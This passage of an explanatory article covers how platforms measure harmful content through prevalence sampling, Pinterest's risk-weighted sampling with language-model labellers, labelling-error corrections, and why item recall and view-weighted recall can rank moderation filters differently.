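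Holdouts have drawbacks. Users in the two groups interact, so likes and shares from people on the old filter may push a violating post up the rankings for everyone. The company also knowingly leaves some people exposed to posts that the new filter would have removed. That may be tolerable for spam but not for child sexual abuse. Comparing a new filter with the old one is less risky than comparing it with no filter, but it measures only the improvement over the old filter.

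If the company cannot randomise users, it can launch the filter in some countries first and use similar countries as controls. Because the three factors multiply, it should compare proportional changes. Suppose prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.09% in the launch countries (0.9 times its starting level) and rises from 0.05% to 0.06% in the controls (1.2 times). Dividing 0.9 by 1.2 gives 0.75, which suggests that the filter cut violating views by 25%. The estimate holds only if posting and ranking would otherwise have changed in the same proportion in both groups.

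Instagram provides a rough control for the fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta reported no notable change in nudity on Instagram over the same two quarters, which makes a general drop in such posts a less likely explanation. But Meta did not say whether it had used the same language models on Instagram, so the comparison supports its account only weakly.

The large platforms can run better tests than this. *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps*, a press release from the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, describes internal documents that emerged in lawsuits against Snap and YouTube. The documents show that both companies collect detailed data on user behaviour and can evaluate safety measures, but their published EU risk assessments contain little evidence that those measures work. Most of the examples concern parental controls and screen-time reminders, so the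 documents are better evidence that the companies could test their filters than that they have tested them and withheld the results.

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence barely reflects wrongful removals, so a company that removed every post except one harmless picture would have a prevalence of zero.

Prevalence can also fall when a less extreme filter makes many more mistakes. Suppose the service in the worked example lowers its threshold. The filter now catches another 100 violating items, which would have had 3,000 views, but it also removes another 5,000 permitted items, which would have had 500,000. Prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.07%. Precision falls from 87.5% to about 14%, so most of the removals are now mistakes. Losing the permitted views shrinks the denominator, which raises prevalence very slightly, but far too little to discourage the company from lowering the threshold.

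Prevalence doesn't count permitted posts removed by mistake, so when a platform tries to remove fewer of them, prevalence can show any resulting rise in views of violating content but not the drop in mistakes. In August 2025, Meta said it had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. It also said that changes to reduce mistakes had raised the prevalence of violent content on Facebook.

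A percentage also doesn't show how many violating views there were. YouTube declined to give a total when it released its rate, as Wakabayashi reported, and argued that a percentage better shows how significant the problem is on the platform as a whole. At a rate of 0.17%, every billion views include 1.7 million views of violating videos. On a growing service, the total can rise while the rate falls. For example, 0.20% of 10 billion views is 20 million, while 0.15% of 20 billion is 30 million. YouTube publishes the number of removed videos in each of several view ranges, but the highest range is "10,000+", and the counts leave out videos that the company never caught.

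Prevalence also doesn't show who saw the content. Ten thousand violating views could mean one view each for 10,000 people or 1,000 views each for ten people, perhaps teenagers to whom the recommendation system keeps showing videos about self-harm. A global figure also hides differences between countries. If a country with 2% of a service's views has a prevalence of 2% and the rest of the world has 0.06%, the global prevalence is about 0.1%, even though a view in that country is more than 30 times as likely to be of violating content as a view elsewhere.

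Prevalence calculations leave out some parts of a service. In 2022, Meta said its measurement covered the areas that accounted for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but not every area or language. YouTube's rate covers videos but not comments, although the company had removed 7 billion comments in about three years by the time it published the rate. Private messages are even harder to include, because a company cannot sample them for review if they are encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Measured prevalence can therefore fall when abuse moves from public posts to private messages.

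### Three outside reviews

Outside experts reviewed these metrics in 2019, 2021 and 2022. They looked at how the companies sampled content and calculated the figures, but no review had outsiders label a sample of views themselves.

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, whose members were experts in statistics, criminology and governance, and gave them confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content. The group asked whether Facebook identified violations accurately, whether its metrics were the most informative, and what else the public needed to know. According to Plumb, the group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way police forces measure crime. It also judged Facebook's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy to be well designed, "if executed as described", so it was assessing the design and not certifying that Facebook followed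 it.

The group made 15 recommendations. It asked Facebook to publish figures on accuracy and to break prevalence down by region, which would have exposed differences that a global average hides. Facebook planned to adopt some of the recommendations and rejected a few as unfeasible. Its longer reply, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), supported greater transparency but cautioned that releasing data has risks. Facebook also said that one of its tests for a public metric was whether it reflected how the company judged itself internally.

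When YouTube first published its rate, no independent auditor had checked the figures. Google then paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the method. Barnett read internal documents, interviewed staff and tested YouTube's sampling design on an invented population of views. He called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he did not assess the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and he had no access to YouTube's underlying data or code. He also misstated the result in his conclusion, giving the share of violating views as about 0.01% when his own table gives 0.18%.

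The accounting firm EY examined whether Meta had suitable internal controls and had calculated its published metrics for the last quarter of 2021 according to its own definitions. Meta (2022) said its controls included computing each metric at least twice, with separate software, and comparing the results. EY concluded that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair "in all material respects".

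Unlike the earlier reviewers, EY checked actual figures as well as the design of the method. However, it expressed no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether content reviewers had labelled items correctly. If they had systematically missed hate speech in a language they understood poorly, Meta could have followed its stated method exactly and still published a prevalence figure that was too low. EY also cautioned that different but equally acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

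## How prevalence is estimated and how labelling errors distort it

A prevalence estimate is imprecise if the sample of views is small. It can also be wrong, however large the sample is, if the labeller (a person or a language model) makes mistakes.

### The cost of a random sample

The simplest design gives every view the same chance of entering the sample. As Facebook explained, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to come up than a post with one. The share of sampled views that went to violating items is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, meaning it would be right on average over many such samples.

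The number of labels needed is:

labels = 1.96² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If prevalence is 0.05% and the company wants to know it to within 0.01 percentage points, it needs about 192,000 labelled views, of which only about 96 will be of violating content.

Those 96 determine the precision of the estimate. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) gives YouTube's rule of thumb that estimating prevalence to within 20% of its true value requires finding roughly 100 violating items. For policies that are violated less often, YouTube usually found no violating videos in its random samples.

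### Pinterest's sampling system

A company can label suspicious items more often than others and then correct its prevalence estimate for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Pinterest's system has run daily for more than a year.

Each day, the system gives every item that received at least one view a weight:

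weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. An item without a score gets the day's median score. The small constant keeps every weight above zero, because no later correction can account for items that had no chance of entering the sample. The full formula also has exponents on the views and the score, but Pinterest sets both to 1.

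An item's draw probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. To draw the sample in one pass through its logs, the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each item, divides the negative logarithm of that number by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Heavier items tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be sampled.

After labelling, the system estimates prevalence as a ratio:

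prevalence = sum of (views ÷ draw probability) over the violating items in the sample ÷ sum of (views ÷ draw probability) over all items in the sample

The following invented example has 10 million views and 10,000 labels. For simplicity, every item has one of two risk scores, and the small constant is left out.

| | Risk score 0.99 | Risk score 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the service | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
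| Views × risk score | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Draws | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violating items among the draws | 400 | 1 |
| Weight of each draw in the estimate | 1.01 | 100 |

About 4% of the draws are violating, which is far above the true prevalence because half the draws went to 1% of the views. The last row corrects for this by weighting each draw by the item's views divided by its draw probability. Draw probability is proportional to views times risk score, so the views cancel, leaving a weight of 1 ÷ risk score. The weights of the 401 violating draws add up to 400 × 1.01 + 1 × 100, or about 504. The weights of all 10,000 draws add up to about 505,050, so the estimate is 504 ÷ 505,050, or 0.1%.

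As with stratified sampling, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this on an invented population of 300,000 items by making the scores worse at separating violating items from permitted ones. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the range of uncertainty widened by 27% when the scores were moderately degraded and by 63% when they were severely degraded. Pinterest can therefore replace its enforcement models without shifting its prevalence figures, although it may need more labels to keep them precise.

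Pinterest can also use the same sample to estimate prevalence by country, by item age or by the part of the app where people saw the item, because it stores each sampled item's views in these categories. The estimate for a small country will be less precise, because few of the violating items in the sample will have been viewed there.

### How precise the estimate is

Pinterest publishes each estimate on its internal dashboards with a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If *a* is a draw's weight in the estimate and *y* is 1 for a violating item and 0 for a permitted one, the standard error is approximately:

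standard error = √(sum of a² × (y − estimate)²) ÷ sum of a

In the example, the margin is about 0.04 percentage points either side of 0.1%. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 10 violating ones and have a margin of 0.06 points. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 40,000 labels with Pinterest's design and about 96,000 with random sampling.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the example comes from the one violating item with a low risk score, which accounts for a fifth of the estimate. If 0.02% of low-score views are violating, there is a 37% chance that 5,000 draws from them will include no violating views. The estimate would then be 0.08%, with an interval from 0.072% to 0.088% that looks very precise but excludes the true value.

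Liu found the same problem at YouTube, where the usual interval was too narrow when the low-risk group contained few violating videos. Targeted sampling makes this worse because it takes fewer draws from that group. Liu instead used an interval designed for small counts and suggested drawing 10–50% of the sample by views alone. Pinterest re-estimates prevalence on random resamples of the day's draws and flags results that depend on a few heavily weighted items, but resampling cannot add a kind of item the original sample missed.

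Favouring risky items too strongly also makes the estimate less precise. In Pinterest's simulation, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone, and squaring the score narrowed it by another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sample was now violating. The interval widened because a few items with tiny draw probabilities dominated each estimate.

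Pinterest checks for this using the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights *a*, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. In the example above, it is about 5,100 out of 10,000. In Pinterest's simulation with the fourth power, it fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

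Effective sample size reflects the precision lost to uneven weights but ignores the precision gained from sampling more violating items. The sample in the example gives a more precise estimate than 10,000 random views would, even though its effective size is only half as large. In the test with degraded scores, the interval widened by 63% while effective size hardly changed. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violating items it finds.

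On the live service, weighting by risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest calculates that it can typically detect a change of 5.0–6.5% in a policy's weekly average. Outsiders can't check these results against its data because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential.

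### Reporting only an upper limit

Some violations are so rare that even a well-designed sample may contain none. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* that, under some Facebook policies, between one item in 10,000 and one in 100,000 was violating. They defined prevalence as the share of violating items among those still up after automatic removal, not as a share of views, but the statistical problem is the same.

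Facebook could label about 1,000 items per policy per day. It could pool at most 30 days of labels, or about 30,000 items, because a longer period would hide sudden increases. If none of 30,000 randomly chosen items violates the policy, an estimate of zero is almost certainly too low. The company can instead calculate the highest rate reasonably compatible with the sample. At Facebook's chosen confidence level of 97.5%, that rate is about 3.7 ÷ 30,000, or 0.012%.

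In practice, Facebook grouped items by classifier score and, across all the groups combined, added the equivalent of one imaginary violating item and one imaginary permitted item. A group with no violating items in the sample therefore got a small positive rate instead of zero. For low-prevalence policies, the figure Facebook gave regulators was the upper limit.

An upper limit is reassuring if it is low, but it is a poor measure of progress. If the true rate rises from 0.001% to 0.005%, a published limit of 0.05% may not change. The limit can also fall just because the company labelled more items.

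### Language models as labellers

Pinterest once relied on human labels, which made prevalence studies slow and infrequent. It now gives a language model the sampled item and the policy, and the model returns a label with a short reason. Labelling takes less than a day instead of days or weeks, and costs about 95% less. The system can process more than a million items a day, roughly 100 times as many as human reviewers could.

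Tian and colleagues, also at Pinterest, reported greater savings, of more than 30 times. They compared the model with a majority vote of three reviewers, which costs about three times as much as a single review, so the different baseline may explain much of the gap.

Pinterest adopts a model for a policy only if its results are close enough to those of three human reviewers and to labels from the company's policy specialists. After that, people check a random subsample each day, and Pinterest regularly retests the model on updated specialist labels. The next table shows results for one policy, as percentage-point differences from a single non-specialist reviewer. Newer models have since replaced the models in the table.

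| Who or what judged the items | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.7 | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.3 | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.7 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority vote of three language-model judgments | +3.7 | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The vote of three language-model judgments had a lower false positive rate than the single reviewer, but it missed more violations. Recall differed by 18 points between Gemini and Claude, so switching models could noticeably change measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. Pinterest therefore keeps the same model version where it can.

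Even at these prices, labelling a separate sample for every experiment is too expensive, according to *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest instead labels one sample, estimates how often items with each risk score violate policy, and applies those rates to everything each group of users in an experiment saw.

This shortcut works only if items with the same score are equally likely to be violating in every group. Suppose 10% of items with a certain score are violating, and a new filter removes most of those while leaving the permitted ones up. The shortcut would still count 10% of the remaining items as violating and miss most of the filter's benefit. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that every such technique assumes something stays stable from one dataset to another, and that the estimate can be wrong if it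 doesn't.

### How labelling errors change the estimate

At Pinterest, day-to-day changes in measured prevalence often come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in what people post. Collecting more labels doesn't correct labelling errors.

Suppose a sample contains a million views, and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are violating. The labeller has a recall of 90%, so it recognises 900 of the 1,000. It also has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly marks 999 of the 999,000 permitted views as violating. The company counts 1,899 violating views and measures a prevalence of about 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. More than half of the violations it counted were not violations. In general:

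measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

The same labeller does well or badly depending on how common violations are.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | −9% |
| 1% | 1.00% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% |

At a true prevalence of 1%, the misses and false positives happen to cancel out. When violations are rarer, there are fewer to miss but about as many permitted views to misjudge, so false positives outnumber misses and inflate the measured figure. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, cutting the labeller's recall from 90% to 50% would lower the measured figure to 0.15%, which is closer to the truth even though the labeller is worse.

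These errors also distort trends. If a better filter halves true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.05%, measured prevalence falls by less than a quarter, from 0.19% to about 0.145%. If the company had instead left the filter alone and halved its labeller's false positive rate, measured prevalence would have fallen to 0.14%, so readers could not tell from the published figures which change had occurred.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that works equally well here. It rearranges the formula above:

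true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which gives 0.1%.

The correction is exact if the company knows its labeller's error rates, but it has to estimate those too. Suppose specialists check 2,000 permitted views and find that the labeller got two wrong. The estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, but any rate from 0.01% to 0.36% is compatible with that result. With those rates, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. To estimate the false positive rate to within 20%, specialists would have to check about 96,000 permitted views, and the company was trying to avoid samples that large.

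The specialists also have to check a representative sample. Pinterest's expert-labelled test set is deliberately hard, so the labeller's false positive rate on it would be too high to use in the correction. Error rates can also differ between popular and obscure items. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates from a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, and weight the results by views.

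Pinterest normally reports its figures without the correction, applying it only when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence or when the model's results drift too far from those of human reviewers. It investigates sudden increases by labelling the same items again and having specialists review the items labelled violating that contribute most to the estimate. These checks take little work because few sampled items are labelled violating. Specialists usually find that the false positives are borderline, so an inflated figure may still reflect content that many people dislike, even though it is an error under the written policy.

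Measuring prevalence therefore depends on the per-item accuracy of the labeller instead of the filter, and the labeller's false positive rate has to be very low. In describing YouTube's method, Liu assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and leaves reviewer error for a later article.

### When reviewer training raises prevalence

Changes in labelling have raised Meta figures other than the one for violent content on Facebook. In the second quarter of 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose. Meta attributed the rise to better measurement and said that views of such content had not actually increased.

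In the third quarter, the reported prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta said this was "largely due" to reviewer training and changes to how reviewers worked. In the fourth quarter, the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose again, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta gave the same explanation.

If that explanation is right, the earlier figures were probably much too low. The midpoints of the two ranges are 0.065% and 0.10%. If the content was the same in both quarters and the reviewers made no false positives, recall before the training was 65% of recall afterwards. Reviewers would then have missed at least about a third of the violating views before the training.

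The increase could also have come from new false positives. If the training made reviewers stricter and they wrongly marked another 35 of every 100,000 permitted views as violating, the figure would have risen by the same amount. Meta presents the changes as improvements, which is plausible, but the published ranges don't show which kind of error changed.

A company can separate the two causes by keeping old samples and having the newly trained reviewers label them again. If the old sample's prevalence rises to the new level, what people saw has not changed. Policy specialists can then check the items where the old and new labels differ. Pinterest periodically relabels older samples to compare results across changes in its policies and prompts. Meta's announcements include no figures from such a test.

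Meta sometimes revises past figures. According to its *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), it first estimated the prevalence of violent content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 at 0.05–0.06%, then changed the estimate to about 0.07%, outside the original range. Meta does not explain the change there. A confidence interval normally accounts only for random sampling error, so a mistake in labelling or data processing can easily put the true value outside it.

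### When the filter and the labeller miss the same things

Human reviewers and an automated filter often make different mistakes, so people can find violations in the sample that the filter missed. This safeguard is weaker when similar models both filter content and review the sample. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is moving more of its human review to language models by the end of 2026. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, but it has not said whether the same models review content and measure prevalence.

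Suppose a service has 10 million views, of which 10,000 go to violating posts that got past its filter. Of those 10,000 views, 4,000 go to posts that use new slang the filter doesn't detect. The company then improves the filter, and views of the other violating posts fall from 6,000 to 600, while the slang posts get as many views as before. The table shows what two labellers would measure. Both recognise 90% of the violating posts they can understand and make no false positives, but only the first understands the slang.

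| | Before the improvement | After the improvement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.100% | 0.046% | −54% |
| Measured by a labeller that understands the slang | 0.090% | 0.041% | −54% |
| Measured by a labeller that doesn't | 0.054% | 0.005% | −90% |

The second labeller makes the improvement look much larger than it was. This problem grows as the filter improves, because violations that both models miss make up a growing share of those that remain. After the improvement, the second labeller detects only 12% of the remaining violations, even though it would have detected most of the violating posts that users originally uploaded. A recall figure from a general test set would not show this.

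Shared mistakes can also hide wrongful removals. If both models classify a harmless joke as a threat, the filter removes it and the labeller counts the removal as correct, so measured enforcement precision is higher than true precision.

Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest's labeller is independent of its enforcement models and that Pinterest never uses the labels to remove anything. This prevents the most direct form of the problem, but they don't test whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Separate models can still do so if they were trained on similar data or follow the same unclear policy.

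Human audits can detect shared blind spots, but a small random audit probably won't. In the example, the slang posts account for 0.04% of views. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen views has a 67% chance of finding none of those posts. Auditors would need to check about 7,500 views to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing views by risk score would make the posts even harder to find, because the models give them low scores.

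User reports are a better way to find blind spots, since they don't depend on what the models recognise. They are too uneven to yield a prevalence figure, but a few reports of the same unfamiliar phrase can reveal one of these blind spots. The company can then search for the phrase and estimate how many views it gets. Pinterest draws on user reports when it adds items to its expert-labelled test set. It also reruns its labelling model on an unchanged version of the set, which can reveal a software fault but not a kind of violation that the set lacks.

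An audit can also miss errors when reviewers and models follow the same mistaken guidance, because they will agree with each other and both be wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore measure agreement among labellers separately from correctness, which they judge against the specialists' labels. Those labels are expensive, so the company can check only a small part of each day's sample against them.

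## Why the two metrics can rank the same filters in opposite order

Prevalence and per-item accuracy can rank filters differently even if a company measures both without error. A filter that catches nearly all violating posts may still miss the few that most people see.

### Two filters compared

Suppose users publish 1,010 violating posts on a service during a period when it has 1 billion views. Without a filter, ten of the posts would draw 100,000 views each, and the other 1,000 would draw 100 views each. The total would be 1.1 million violating views, a prevalence of 0.11%. The ten viral posts would account for 91% of those violating views.

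The company tests two filters. We assume for now that each filter removes the posts it catches before anyone sees them, and that total views stay at 1 billion because people look at something else instead. "Item recall" below is ordinary recall, in which every post counts once.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Viral posts caught, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Small posts caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 600 |
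| Item recall | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| Violating views prevented | 595,000 | 960,000 |
| View-weighted recall | 54.1% | 87.3% |
| Violating views remaining | 505,000 | 140,000 |
| Remaining prevalence | 0.05% | 0.014% |

Filter A misses 55 violating posts and filter B misses 401, but violating posts get 3.6 times as many views with filter A. Five of the posts filter A misses are viral, and they account for 500,000 of the 505,000 views that its missed posts receive.

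Filter A still does better than filter B on every per-item score, and worse on prevalence, when precision is included. If each filter also removes 50 permitted posts by mistake, filter A has a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 95%, while filter B has a precision of 92% and an F1 score of 73%.

When two filters are applied to the same posts on the same service, the base rate and relative reach are the same for both, so view-weighted recall and prevalence always rank the filters in the same order. Item recall and prevalence therefore rank them differently exactly when item recall and view-weighted recall do.

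### Where the gap comes from

For each violating post, let *v* be the number of views it would get without the filter, and let *c* be 1 if the filter catches it and 0 if not. All averages below are over violating posts.

item recall = average of *c*

view-weighted recall = average of (*v* × *c*) ÷ average of *v*

The covariance of two quantities shows whether they tend to rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

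covariance of *v* and *c* = average of (*v* × *c*) − (average of *v* × average of *c*)

Dividing both sides by the average of *v* turns the first term on the right into view-weighted recall and the second into item recall. This gives:

view-weighted recall − item recall = covariance of *v* and *c* ÷ average of *v*

The equation holds exactly for any filter and any set of violating posts. In the example, the average post would get 1,089 views without a filter. Filter A catches posts with few views more reliably than viral ones, so its covariance is negative, at −441. Dividing by 1,089 gives a gap of −40 percentage points. For filter B, the covariance is 294 and the gap is +27 points.

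Filter A's item recall is 34 points higher than filter B's, but filter B's covariance term is 67 points higher than filter A's, so filter B leads by 33 points on view-weighted recall. In general, the two metrics rank a pair of filters in opposite order when the filter with lower item recall has the higher covariance term, and the difference in covariance terms is larger than the difference in item recall.

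A weak correlation between views and detection is enough to cause this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation is only −0.20 for filter A and 0.06 for filter B. The gaps are large because covariance also depends on how much views vary, and here the standard deviation of views is nine times the average. Audiences on real platforms are also very uneven, as the YouTube and TikTok samples in the first section show.

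### When detection depends on audience

If a post's chance of being caught doesn't depend on the size of its audience, the expected covariance is zero and the two recalls agree on average, though they can still differ by luck. A filter that catches each post with 80% probability would catch eight of the ten viral posts on average, but it could easily catch six or all ten, and each viral post accounts for nine percentage points of view-weighted recall.

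New formats tend to make the covariance negative. A classifier learns from old examples, so it may miss a new kind of meme or a new slang term just as it becomes popular. Once reviewers find the original post, the company can add it to its database of known material and block thousands of copies, most of which few people would have seen. Each blocked copy raises item recall, but by then many people have already seen the original.

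Special treatment for popular accounts has a similar effect. If a company requires an extra round of review before it removes a celebrity's post, the filter will miss more posts with large audiences, or catch them later.

User reports shift the covariance in the opposite direction. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 reports a violating post. A post with 100 views then has a 1% chance of at least one report, while a post with 100,000 views is almost certain to get one. The review queues described in the first section also prioritise popular posts, because they factor in how fast a post is spreading. The policy in Meta's *Posts that indicate suspicious virality* has a similar effect, since it lets the company temporarily limit the distribution of posts that spread unexpectedly widely, especially outside the poster's own country.

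*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence on which of these effects is stronger. Goldstein and colleagues studied Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers and influencers from mid-December 2020 to mid-January 2021. Another research team had been recording the posts every day, so they could see which ones later disappeared. In the first three weeks, 0.28% of all posts disappeared. Among viral posts (defined as those with at least 14,600 likes, shares and comments), 61 out of 9,768 disappeared, or 0.62%.

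Viral posts were therefore more than twice as likely to be removed, as one would expect if reports and review queues outweighed the effects that make removal less likely. But these are removal rates rather than recall, because nobody checked how many violating posts stayed up. Viral posts may also have been removed more often simply because they broke the rules more often.

### Weights between items and views

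Item recall gives every violating post a weight of 1, and view-weighted recall gives it a weight equal to its views. Both belong to a family in which the weight is the number of views raised to a power *a*:

recall at *a* = sum of *v*^*a* over caught violating posts ÷ sum of *v*^*a* over all violating posts

Setting *a* to 0 gives item recall, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1. Setting it to 1 gives view-weighted recall. Values in between count a popular post for more than an obscure one, but by less than the ratio of their audiences. At *a* = 0.5, for example, a post with 1,000 times as many views counts for about 32 times as much. (Dobi and colleagues' sampling formula has the same kind of exponent on views, but there it affects which items Pinterest labels and not what the estimate measures.)

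| *a* | Small posts that one viral post counts for | Recall of filter A | Recall of filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 92.6% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 84.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.65 | 89 | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| 0.75 | 178 | 66.2% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 54.1% | 87.3% |

The ranking flips at *a* ≈ 0.65. Filter B catches four more viral posts than filter A, and filter A catches 350 more small ones, so filter B is better whenever a viral post counts for more than 350 ÷ 4 = 87.5 small posts. A viral post here has 1,000 times the views of a small one, so it counts for 1,000 to the power *a* small posts, which equals 87.5 when *a* is about 0.647.

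The flip point shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of metric. If filter B caught all ten viral posts and 940 small ones, it would lead once a viral post counted for more than two small ones, which happens at *a* = 0.1. Someone who gave audience size even a little weight would prefer it. If one filter catches at least as many posts of every size as another, and more of some, it wins at every value of *a*.

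### When removal comes late

The comparison so far assumes that both filters remove posts before anyone sees them, but real filters often act later. A post removed after 80% of the views it would otherwise have received still counts as a full success in per-item accuracy, but removing it prevents only 20% of its exposure.

Suppose filter B needs user reports to find viral posts, so each of the nine it catches has already had 80,000 views. Removal then prevents only 20,000 views on each of these posts, or 180,000 in total. Filter B also prevents 60,000 views on small posts, which brings the total to 240,000, or 21.8% of the 1.1 million. Prevalence is 0.086%, worse than with filter A, but filter B's item recall is still 60.3%.

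To beat filter A on prevalence, filter B has to remove the viral posts it catches early enough to prevent at least 59% of their views.

The covariance equation can account for timing if *c* is the share of a post's eventual views that the filter prevents, rather than 0 or 1, and the average of *c* replaces item recall. For each of these nine posts, *c* is 0.2. View-weighted recall can therefore be lower than item recall either because the filter catches popular posts less often or because it catches posts too late, however popular they are.

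### How much exposure removal prevents

A given delay in removing a post matters more when the post gathers its audience quickly. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of a post's half-life, the time it takes to collect half of its engagement. The half-life was 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram, 24 hours on LinkedIn, 8.8 days on YouTube and nearly four months on Pinterest. If these estimates are right, removing a typical YouTube video after one day prevents most of its engagement, while removing a typical tweet after one day prevents very little.

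The Facebook posts that Goldstein and colleagues studied drew 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. The median removed post was still up 21 hours after publication. The researchers estimated how much engagement removal had prevented by assuming that engagement with removed posts would have grown as it did on surviving posts from the same page, and they made separate estimates for viral posts. In the three weeks before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, removals prevented 21.2% of the predicted engagement.

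Of the 3,843 posts removed in those weeks, 61 were viral, but they had drawn 44.8% of the engagement. They also stayed up longer than other removed posts, for a median of at least 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 likes, shares and comments, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Removing a viral post an hour earlier would therefore have prevented about 200 times as much engagement as removing another post an hour earlier.

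After the riot, Facebook announced new rules, and on January 12 it began removing older posts. Removals rose from 183 a day to 575. Nearly half of them involved posts that had been up for more than 30 hours, and these late removals prevented only 0.6% of the posts' predicted engagement. By the study's figures, they prevented about 15,000 of the 569,000 likes, shares and comments that all removals prevented in those four days. In a count of removed posts, the late removals would carry almost as much weight as the others.

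The method can underestimate or overestimate how much removals prevent. The researchers observed posts only once a day, so they could miss posts that Facebook removed within hours, which are the removals that prevent the most. But a post may have stayed up for up to a day after they last saw it, in which case removing it prevented less than they estimated. They also could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post.

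Edelson and colleagues' study of posts from 2023, described in the first section, used a similar approach with more frequent checks and found that removals prevented a slightly larger share of engagement. According to Northeastern University, most of the removed posts were spam, so neither this result nor the earlier one shows how quickly Facebook removes violent threats, for example.

Schneider and Rizoiu modelled chain reactions instead. In their model, a harmful post prompts replies and reposts, some of which are harmful and prompt more in turn. Let *n* be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly causes, and let *m* be the number it causes before removal. With *n* below 1, the chain eventually dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *n*) posts, including the first. If moderators remove every harmful post after the same delay, the average falls to 1 ÷ (1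 − *m*), so:

share of harmful posts prevented = (*n* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Suppose moderators remove each harmful post after it has directly caused 90% of the harmful posts it would cause if left up. If *n*, the average number each post directly causes without removal, is 0.75, then *m*, the average with removal, is 0.675, and removal prevents 23% of the harmful posts. If *n* is 0.44, *m* is 0.396, and removal prevents only 7%. With the same relative delay, removal prevents a larger share of harmful posts when content is more contagious, because each prevented post would have led to more others.

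The model was fitted to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, *n* was typically 0.75, and removal within 24 hours would have prevented about 29% of harmful posts. For #americafirst and a similar hashtag, *n* was typically 0.44, and removal would have prevented 13%. These results are more hopeful than Twitter's short half-life suggests. They may be too hopeful, because the model assumes that moderators find every harmful post in the chain. It also counts posts, not the views they receive.

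*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined a simulation with real removal times. The study simulated posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts, linked in a network based on Twitter data, and compared runs with different removal delays to runs with no removal. When the average delay for illegal posts was under nine hours, removal prevented at least 95% of the illegal content in circulation. With an average delay of one day, it prevented about 60% of the views of illegal posts. Beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in people's feeds.

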